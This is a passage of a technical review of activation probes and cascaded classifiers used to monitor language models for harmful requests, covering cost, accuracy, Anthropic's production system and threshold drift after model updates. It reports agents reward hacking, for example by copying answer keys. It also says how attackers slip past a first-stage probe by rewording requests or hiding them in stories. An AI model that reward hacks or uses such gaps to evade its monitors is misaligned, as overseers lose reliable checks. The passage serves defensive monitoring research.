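where $s$ is the prompt length, $v$ the vocabulary size and $d_{\text{ff}}$ the width inside the feed-forward step. The bracket counts the rows of weights that every prompt token passes through, and $s$ multiplies it because the detector reads one token while the backbone processes all of them. For Llama 3 8B the bracket comes to about 2.16 million. Reading all 32 layers for two classes then costs about 0.00001% of prefill on a 256-token prompt.

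SIREN's published saving needs more care. Jiao and colleagues report that a guard model requires about four times as much computation as SIREN. For a guard that writes a verdict of $K$ tokens after a prompt of $S$ tokens, they count

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl[\,2L(S+k)d + 2N\,\bigr],$$

with $S = 128$ and $K = 4$. The term $2N$ is the cost of passing one token through the network, so the sum covers four tokens and omits nearly all the work of reading the prompt. Both systems have to do that work if they run separately. The first verdict token comes out of prefill, so the guard processes 131 tokens and SIREN 128, a difference of about 2%.

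If SIREN instead reuses the activations of a model that is already answering the user, it adds only its own small network. On Qwen3-4B, that network has about 14 million parameters and runs once per prompt, using roughly 28 million FLOPs. The guard then needs about 37,000 times as much computation as SIREN, and neither case gives a factor of four.

Generating a few verdict tokens can add proportionally much more time than FLOPs, because each decoding pass has to read all the weights from memory to produce a single token. In the TACIT timings, one decoding pass took about a third as long as reading a whole trajectory. At that rate, reading a trajectory and generating a four-token verdict would take about twice as long as reading the trajectory alone.

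Combining several backbones reduces the saving. Jiao and colleagues found that SIREN scored 87.7% F1 on Qwen3-4B together with two smaller models, one point more than on Qwen3-4B alone. If Qwen3-4B is the model serving users, its activations are already computed, but the two smaller models need their own full passes. They have about 1.84 billion parameters in total and would add about 46% to the computation for prefill.

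### Measured times

FLOP counts predict running time poorly for computations this small. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, timed a linear probe and other detectors of harmful prompts.

| Detector | Time |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, sharing a forward pass | 4 ms |
| Linear probe, with its own forward pass | 26 ms |
| Latent Guard, another activation-based detector, with its own pass | 16 ms |
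| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 74 ms |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 90 ms |

The gap between the probe's 26 ms and the guards' times doesn't measure how much computation a probe saves, because the guards ran on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, and the probe ran on a slower laptop card. The probe's backbone was also probably much smaller than the guards, since the main experiments used models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and a guard that small might have been just as quick.

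The 4 ms is more informative. At 15% of the standalone time, it is surprisingly long for a step that does almost no arithmetic. A likely reason is that Llorente-Saguer's code scores the activations with NumPy, which runs on the main processor, so the activations first have to be copied from the graphics card.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues timed their classifier on Llama 8B, with much lower overheads.

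| Prompts at once | Classifier on all layers | Prefill, 256 tokens each | Prefill, 1,024 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 ms | 40 ms | 118 ms |
| 2 | 0.24 ms | 63 ms | 223 ms |
| 8 | 0.83 ms | 219 ms | 845 ms |

The classifier takes between 0.1% and 0.5% as long as prefill in these rows. For a single 256-token prompt, that share is more than 40,000 times what the FLOP formula predicts. Reading one layer took 0.13 ms, and doing 32 times as much arithmetic added only 0.08 ms. Most of the time is probably spent starting operations on the graphics card, so reducing a probe's FLOPs further would save very little time.

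Even a larger probe is quick. Khatri and colleagues trained a six-layer network on the final activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and it ran in under 1 ms, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 ms. They compare the delays of the two approaches as

$$T_{\text{guard}} = T_{\text{prompt filter}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{response filter}} + 2T_{\text{network}}, \qquad T_{\text{probe system}} = \max(T_{\text{model}}, T_{\text{probe}}).$$

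The first formula assumes that the model waits for the prompt filter. An operator can instead run them in parallel and hold back the answer until the filter finishes, which hides most of the delay but uses just as much computation. The second formula assumes that nothing waits for the probe. If the probe has to approve a prompt before the user sees the first word, its running time adds to the prefill time, but few users would notice a delay of under 1 ms.

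### Memory, data and upkeep

A guard also takes up memory even when idle. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 3 4B needs 8.0 GB for its weights, and 12.7 GB in total including the keys and values for a text of about 32,000 tokens. Truncating Qwen3-4B at layer 22 reduces its weights from 8.0 GB to about 5.2 GB. A linear probe on one layer takes 5 KB.

Storing activations takes a lot of space, though. At two bytes per number, one layer of Qwen3-4B produces 5 KB per token, and all 36 layers produce 184 KB, which is more than the 147 KB of keys and values the model keeps for each token. A service that handles a million 1,000-token prompts a day would accumulate about 5 TB of activations daily from a single layer. Scoring each token on the graphics card and keeping only the scores makes more sense, since the scores take up about 4 GB a day. But training a new probe on past traffic then requires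 running the backbone on that traffic again.

Batching also reduces the average processing time per prompt. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' timings, eight 256-token prompts took 219 ms together, or 27 ms each, compared with 40 ms for one prompt alone. Most guard comparisons measure latency one request at a time, which can overstate the processing time a guard adds per request on a busy server. Batching also makes halting partway through the layers less useful, as it does with early exit.

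Reusing activations requires access to the running model, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have, while a separate guard needs only the text. Even for the company that runs the model, reading activations takes some engineering. Jiao and colleagues attach SIREN with forward hooks, functions that the software calls with each layer's output. Hooks are easy to add in research code, but serving engines that compile the layers into one fixed sequence of operations may bypass them. The operator then has to modify the engine and maintain the change through later versions.

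The data and computation needed to train a detector vary more than the computation needed to run it. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and one of the fitting methods took less than a millisecond once the activations were available. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' classifier on Llama 8B reached an average F1 of 82.7% with 100 training prompts, 86.2% with 1,000 and 88.1% with the full training set. Training SIREN took 236,528 labelled examples and six hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

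Collecting SIREN's activations takes about as much computation as processing each training example once with a guard of the same size. A service that handles a million requests a day of similar length would save that much in about six hours by not running the guard. Labelling the examples can take more computation than collecting the activations. Cunningham and colleagues labelled their probe's training data with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, which takes far more computation to run than the probe, although labels from their synthetic-data pipeline worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available examples didn't improve the probe.

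The work of fitting and testing a probe may have to be repeated whenever the monitored model changes. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. In three of four model families, this lowered AUROC by at most 0.01. In Gemma 3 1B, the old direction caught 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while one fitted to the instruction-tuned version caught 75%. Refitting takes little computation, but the operator also has to reset the threshold and test it again on thousands of harmless cases. A guard that reads only text needs no refitting when the monitored model changes, and it can serve several models, whereas each model needs its own probe.

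## Accuracy compared with a full-model classifier

A probe that reuses activations is usually less accurate than a classifier made from the whole model. The size of the gap depends on whether that classifier is a language model fine-tuned on the probe's training data or one given only written instructions. The gap also tends to be larger at the low false positive rates that a monitor on general traffic needs.

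### Against fine-tuned classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 study of reused activations gives the cleanest comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues trained the probes and the full classifiers on the same roughly 70,000 prompts about biological weapons. The full classifiers were language models of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest was the same size as the monitored model, and the others used about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation.

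The test was harder than the training data. About 4,000 of its harmful prompts disguised dangerous biology questions, using some methods that were absent from the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. Many of the harmless prompts only seemed harmful, so false positive rates were higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The score was a version of AUROC weighted toward low false positive rates.

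| Detector | Added computation | Where it ranked among the full classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% model |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About level with the 25% model |

The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, and a linear probe's arithmetic requires far less than 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the two better probes as comparable to the 2% model. A probe that needs almost no extra compute can therefore replace a small dedicated classifier, but not one as large as the monitored model.

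The last row is the more surprising one, because its detector came close to the largest classifier, whose layers were all trained. Cunningham and colleagues trained only a separate copy of the model's last layer to answer "harmful" or "not" after a question about the prompt, and left the layers below it frozen. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one made no clear difference. The frozen activations evidently contain most of what a full classifier needs, and a linear probe can't extract all of it. The added question doesn't explain the improvement, because a linear probe that also had the question did no better than the moving average.

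On prompts like those in training, the classifiers with retrained layers had a much higher loss than fully trained models with the same test score. Their loss was similar to that of small models that did far worse on the test, so a test on familiar data would not have shown their advantage over the small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a large backbone generalises better to unfamiliar attacks even when its classifier fits the training data less closely.

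The study may make the probes look better than they are, for two reasons. First, the smaller classifiers were trained on amounts of text proportional to their size, and a small model trained for longer might outperform the probe. Second, the human testers had attacked other Claude models without knowing about these detectors, so nobody had tried to evade the probes.

Anthropic's later probe ranked higher. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares an all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from a model about a third of that size. Each was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier and only slightly more than the Haiku one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Classifiers with equal refusal rates on general chat can therefore differ in how often they wrongly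 flag biologists and chemists, whose questions are closest to the forbidden ones.

### Against prompted models

*Activation Monitoring*, an early study of probes as safety monitors, found that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, false positives and generalisation. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on a broader concept, "high-stakes" interactions, where a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with some requests for medical advice.

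"Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes" tested probes that read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were trained on examples written by GPT-4o and tested on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, posts about mental health and records of tool use. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as accurate as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They beat prompted versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, as well as a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

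Oddly, the fine-tuned 12B model, Gemma, did worse than the fine-tuned 8B one. McKenzie and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suspect that they had not found good settings for Gemma. A range such as "8 to 12 billion" parameters is only approximate, since it depends on how well the researchers tuned each model.

At a strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B also caught more than the probes at this threshold, despite having a lower AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

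GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the cases it marked as ambiguous. A probe trained on these labels has an advantage over a prompted model, which has to infer GPT-4o's labelling criteria. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found them consistent with human judgement. This makes the labels credible but doesn't remove the probe's advantage.

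Probes probably win in many cases because of their training data. When McKenzie and colleagues added examples from the test sources to the training set, as few as 32 improved the probe, and with more it outperformed the prompted 70B model. They didn't give the language models the same examples. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared language-model monitors with probes and word-frequency classifiers, and a probe or a word-frequency classifier did best on six of nine tasks. Word-frequency classifiers have no access to activations, so when one beats a language model, it is probably because it learned from labelled examples of the task.

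Reading activations can still improve detection. Gao tested monitors for agents on 762 requests that differed in meaning from the training requests. With thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 5%, a monitor limited to what an observer could see caught 62% of the cases, and one that read activations caught 71%. The activation monitor also raised fewer false alarms, 1.8% against 3.3%. Adding the visible information to the activation monitor did not change its catch rate. Both monitors fell short of the 80% minimum that Gao had set beforehand for a useful alarm.

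### The comparison on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for detecting cyberattack requests with three Gemini models prompted to give a verdict. The table shows the rolling-window attention probe, which they selected for further experiments. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
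| Weighted test error | 2.64 | 2.04 | 2.21 | 3.71 |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 25.5 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 55.4 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 27.4 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 42.5 | 20.7 | 33.9 | 41.8 |

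The probe's weighted error is lower than Flash-Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's. Kramár and colleagues' results don't support their occasional claim that their probes outperform all the language models. Even their best probe, which was trained on long texts, had an error of 2.38%.

The weighted errors also don't match the other rows. Applying the published weights to all nine test sets, including two of harmless prompts not shown here, gives 4.2% for the probe, 3.1% for Flash and 4.1% for Pro. The probe still has the highest error and Flash the lowest, but the probe's gap with Pro shrinks to 0.1 percentage points and its gap with Flash grows to 1.1. Because of this mismatch, the individual rows are a better guide than the weighted totals.

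The rewritten attacks show the probe's main weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into a story containing it, and a second check confirmed that the request still produced a harmful answer. The probe missed 183 of these 431 prompts, compared with 89 for Flash and 146 for Pro. The probe had learned mostly from short, direct requests, whereas a prompted model can work out the request inside a story.

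The probe did much better than the language models on known jailbreaks, which apply a fixed change to a request, such as adding a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. The same string may also interfere with a model instructed to classify the request, though Kramár and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Several choices in the comparison favoured the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. They also tuned the probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error, which they couldn't do for a language model that answers only yes or no. The Gemini models had no training on the task. Eight other prompts didn't significantly improve their results, but fine-tuning might have. The gap between the probe and a full classifier of Flash's quality could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

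### Cases that another monitor misses

A less accurate monitor can still be useful if it catches cases that a more accurate one misses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) argues this for probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying an answer key. Across three open models and three agent benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

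The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for internet text that scored highly along it. One passage described computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Goodfire reports that the resulting probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning, and work well outside their training data.

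Goodfire sells monitors, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The finding is also weaker than it may sound, because a probe can catch runs that a language model misses and still be worse overall. Suppose 100 runs involve reward hacking, a language model catches 80 of them, and a probe catches 60, including 10 that the language model missed. An operator who runs both catches 90. False alarms matter too, and they are easy to overlook when the rate of hacking is high. If 96% of runs involve hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time.

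### Two-stage classifiers

Running a probe and a large classifier on every input would give up the probe's advantage in cost. A two-stage classifier, also called a cascade, runs the probe on everything and the large classifier on only part of the traffic. In its general form it has two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, on the probe's score $s$:

- if $s \le t_0$, the system treats the input as harmless;
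- if $s \ge t_1$, it treats the input as harmful;
- if $s$ lies in between, the second stage decides.

Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the costs of running each stage on one input, and $f$ the share of inputs that reach the second. The average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

If the first-stage probe uses 0.1% of the compute of a forward pass through the monitored model, and 5% of inputs go to a second stage that uses as much compute as a full pass, the average total per input is $0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% = 5.1\%$ of a full pass. Nearly all of this comes from the second stage, so reducing the probe's compute would save very little. A probe that sent only 4% of inputs to the second stage and missed no more attacks would cut the total by about a fifth.

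The formula also explains a result from Anthropic's 2025 study. As a first stage, the retrained layer was generally better than the moving-average probe, but the probe was better when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute. At the 5% limit, the retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough compute for only 0.75% of inputs to reach the second stage, while the probe leaves enough for 4.9%. With either first stage, Cunningham and colleagues used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on every input, without a significant loss in performance.

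For rare harms, the upper threshold $t_1$ saves little computation. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and a very strict $t_1$ catches half of the harmful inputs with a false positive rate of 0.01%, then 50 harmful and 100 harmless inputs per million score above it. Flagging these inputs on the probe's score alone would save only 150 runs of the second stage per million inputs, and two thirds of the flags would be false. It makes more sense to send everything above $t_0$ to the second stage.

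McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, sending 40% of the inputs gave the same AUROC as running that model on all of them. For monitors that were better than the probe, this approach typically reduced compute two- to threefold. The combination never beat the strongest monitor, the prompted 70B model, but came close to it with a fraction of the compute.

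This routing rule suits the test data because half of the inputs were high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the two classes. On traffic where almost everything is harmless, the median input is plainly harmless, and the rule would send inputs to the second stage that don't need it. The larger savings in other studies come from traffic or tests in which only a small share of inputs looks suspicious.

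Kramár and colleagues describe an efficient way to set both thresholds. They start from a system that sends every input to the language model and sort the inputs by probe score. They then calculate how the error would change if the probe decided on its own, clearing inputs at the bottom of the list and flagging inputs at the top. The two ends don't affect each other, so at each step the operator can skip the language model where doing so adds the least error. Some steps lower the error, because the probe is right about inputs that the language model gets wrong.

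The combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. At one highlighted setting, Flash handled 8% of the inputs. By the formula, that would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything if all inputs cost the same, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs far more than a short one. The 1/50 figure may be lower because Flash received mostly short prompts, or it may belong to a different setting. An operator should therefore measure $f$ in tokens rather than requests.

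The error bars on these results are wide and overlap for most settings, so the improvement over Flash is uncertain, but the saving is much larger than any plausible error in the estimate. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every budget, even though Kramár and colleagues did not count the cost of the text that Pro generates while reasoning.

A system can have more than two stages. OpenAI lists an investigative agent and an automated investigation above its probes and model-based reviewer, followed by a human response. If each stage passes on only part of what it receives, the cost of three stages is

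$$C = C_1 + f_1 C_2 + f_1 f_2 C_3,$$

where $f_2$ is the share of the second stage's inputs that reach the third. Suppose that the third stage is an agent that costs as much as 50 full passes, and that it receives 2% of the inputs in the second stage. In the example above, it adds $0.05 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 5\%$ of a pass, about as much as the second stage.

### Why a combination can beat both parts

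Screening inputs with a weak classifier can improve a strong one, partly because the first stage removes some of the second stage's false alarms. Suppose the second stage alone catches 95% of harmful inputs and raises 2,000 false alarms per million harmless ones, and the first stage passes on 98% of harmful inputs and 5% of harmless ones. If the two stages made independent errors, only 100 of the 2,000 false alarms would remain, and the system would catch $0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 93\%$ of harmful inputs. The operator could then lower the second stage's threshold until the false alarms returned to 2,000, and would probably catch more than 95% of harmful inputs.

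In practice, the same harmless inputs tend to confuse both stages, so more false alarms remain. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless found settings at which the two stages together slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone, and they give this explanation. They also found that with strict first-stage thresholds, the combination could do worse than the first stage alone. Their system treats any input the first stage does not pass on as harmless, so a strict threshold misses harmful inputs that the second stage never sees.

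Averaging the two scores helps in another way. Suppose that both detectors' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that harmful inputs score $d$ standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. If the two scores have a correlation of $\rho$ among inputs of the same class, their average separates the classes by

$$d_{\text{avg}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

standard deviations. With $d = 3$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, either detector alone catches 46% of harmful inputs. Their average catches 53% if $\rho = 0.8$ and 65% if $\rho = 0.5$. A modest detector that makes different mistakes can therefore be a better partner than a good one that makes the same mistakes.

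Anthropic's results fit this account. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the Haiku classifier's scores and those of either the probe or the smaller fine-tuned classifier. The Haiku classifier and the probe together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while adding the smaller classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. They chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

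All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from the representations they use. The fine-tuned classifiers compute their own representation of the text, while the probe uses the one the monitored model computed to produce its answer.

### Anthropic's production system

The system that Anthropic built on these results guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is

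$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

There is no upper threshold at which the probe can refuse an exchange alone.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage. The paper compares the system with three predecessors. The oldest used separate classifiers to check prompts and answers. Its successor, the "exchange classifier", was a single model that read each answer together with its prompt, which made it harder for an attacker to hide harmful content in code words. The third placed a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier.

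| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, language model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier two-stage system. In the earlier system, the first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the computation needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total. The new system replaces the first stage with a probe and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which brings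 the total down to 0.055, or 8 times less.

Of the 40-fold saving, a factor of about 3 comes from a newer second-stage classifier and a more efficient way of running it. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from the probe and the two-stage design.

The system saved less compute on real traffic than laboratory results had suggested. On collected attacks, a system of this design had outperformed the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute, which would require passing only about 1% of traffic to that classifier. On real traffic, the system passed on 5.5%, so it used about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The saving depends on this escalation rate, which needs to be measured on real traffic before anyone promises a figure.

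Human testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours of work to find, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions.

One vulnerability is too few to show that the new system is more robust than the earlier ones, although it has the lowest rate in the table. If it had the same rate as the earlier two-stage system, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and at most one about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance of finding at most one would have been about 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to testers over the course of the tests.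 The evidence supports only the narrower claim that computation fell eightfold without a visible loss of robustness.

When a probe replaced the small language model in the last step, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% of requests, or 140 more per million. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.050% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system of this kind, but the two systems immediately before the one with the probe refused fewer requests.

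### Inputs that the second stage never sees

As with early exit, the system misses any harmful input that the first stage clears, however good the second stage is. This reduces accuracy only slightly on a fixed test set. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until the probe gives it a low score. If a certain wording gets past the probe 90% of the time, the system catches at most 10% of requests in that wording, even if the second stage would have caught them all.

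In discussing their own results, Cunningham and colleagues warn that a combination of detectors may do better than its parts on recorded attacks and still be easier to break, if attackers can find inputs that the first stage reliably fails to flag. Running both detectors on every input would force an attacker to evade both, but would require the second detector's full computation each time.

Lowering the first threshold gives partial protection and increases compute by a predictable amount. In the earlier example, passing on 10% of inputs instead of 5% raises compute from 5.1% to 10.1% of a forward pass. For the two-stage system that preceded the probe, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that its own testers had collected. In the production system, the probe also keeps scoring while the model writes, so an attacker has to disguise the answer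 as well as the request.

The operator also learns little about the attacks that get through. The second stage labels only the inputs it receives, so retraining the probe on those labels can reduce its false alarms but gives it no examples of the attacks it missed. Sending a random sample of cleared inputs to the second stage would provide such examples slowly. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and the probe clears 5% of harmful inputs, about 1 in 200,000 cleared inputs is harmful. A service that checked 10,000 cleared inputs a day would come across a missed attack about once every 20 days. Testers who deliberately try to break the system find missed attacks much faster, so Anthropic's hours of human testing are better evidence about the first stage than its month of ordinary traffic.

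## When a working probe stops working

Some probes fail on inputs unlike their training data, such as very long prompts or, in TACIT's case, benchmarks left out of training. A probe can also fail on familiar inputs if the model changes, if the probe only repeats information already available from the model's refusals, or if the activation it reads doesn't contain the concept.

### The backbone changes

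An operator trains a probe on one version of a model and later switches to another version. The new version computes different activations for the same text, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to modified versions of the same models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by that much in 43% of tests. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the information, but along a different direction.

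A probe can also go wrong without any drop in AUROC. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. An update then moves every score by the same amount.

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
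| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The prompts keep their order, so AUROC stays the same, but a different share of each group now lies above the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 16 public model updates. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts on the old version of each model, chose the layer with the best AUROC, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They counted an update as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

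They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. Nine cases start from base models, and in most of these the update is instruction tuning. The update did damage in eight of the nine, always by raising the false positive rate. The other nine cases are mostly updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, either new releases or later steps of training. The update did damage in three of these, raising the rate twice and lowering it once. The table shows five of the 18 cases.

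| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
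| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so tracking it would not have revealed a problem. None of the 18 cases met Duan's criteria for a stale probe (a fall of at least 0.05, or a final value below 0.70).

In the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. If the probe were the first stage of a two-stage classifier, the second stage would process about 15 times as much harmless traffic. The failure in the fourth row is more dangerous because the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before, and an operator could easily mistake the resulting drop in alarms for an improvement.

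The figure of eight damaged cases out of nine probably overstates the risk for a typical operator, who would be replacing one chat model with another. In the first group, Shire and Kim also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text, without the chat formatting those models normally receive. In three of the eight damaged cases, the false positive rate roughly doubled, and the increase fell below the cut-off on some random splits of the data. The second group is more realistic, but both of its updates that raised the false positive rate also changed the formatting or default instructions around each prompt. Of the six updates in that group that changed neither, one did damage.

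It is unclear why Duan found large drops in AUROC after fine-tuning and Shire and Kim did not. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Duan read six fixed layers, while the 18 cases all use the probe's best layer. Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.11 at other layers.

The purpose of the fine-tuning may matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The evidence is weak because they did only one training run per dataset, but it is a reason for operators to recheck a safety probe after a safety update as well.

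### Resetting the threshold

In most cases, the damage came from a shift and a stretch of the harmless scores. If these had mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, an old score $x$ becomes roughly

$$\mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}(x - \mu_0).$$

This formula reproduced the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests on the second group of updates, compared with 46 for a shift alone.

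To check for damage after an update, the operator can keep the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, run them through the new model and count how many the probe flags. On the first group of updates, across many layers, a check based on this count identified 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the others, while one based on AUROC identified 2% of the damaged cases. If the false positive rate has changed, the operator can set a new threshold from the same scores. In all nine cases in the first group, this brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels.

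A new threshold doesn't make the probe any better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the Mistral update in the first row, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. In most other cases, it caught about as many as before or more. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, and only the operator should be able to alter them. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts, which puts a 1% threshold near the tenth-highest score. A 0.1% threshold would depend on the single highest score, so an operator who needs one should store many more prompts.

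Duan recommends a different default repair, realignment, which runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Realignment repaired all 111 stale probes in Duan's targeted test, but Duan judged success by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a probe's threshold. When Shire and Kim tried two kinds of realignment, one left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests, and the other did so in 13. An operator should therefore reset a probe's threshold after realigning it.

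### The probe repeats the model's own judgement

Chat models already refuse many harmful requests. A probe that flags only the requests a model would refuse adds no protection, even if it scores well on a benchmark.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated a model's refusal as a detector and compared probes with it. Their test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked innocent or the harmless ones looked alarming. For each of 15 models, they counted the harmless prompts that the model refused and set every other detector's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts. They then compared how many harmful prompts each detector caught.

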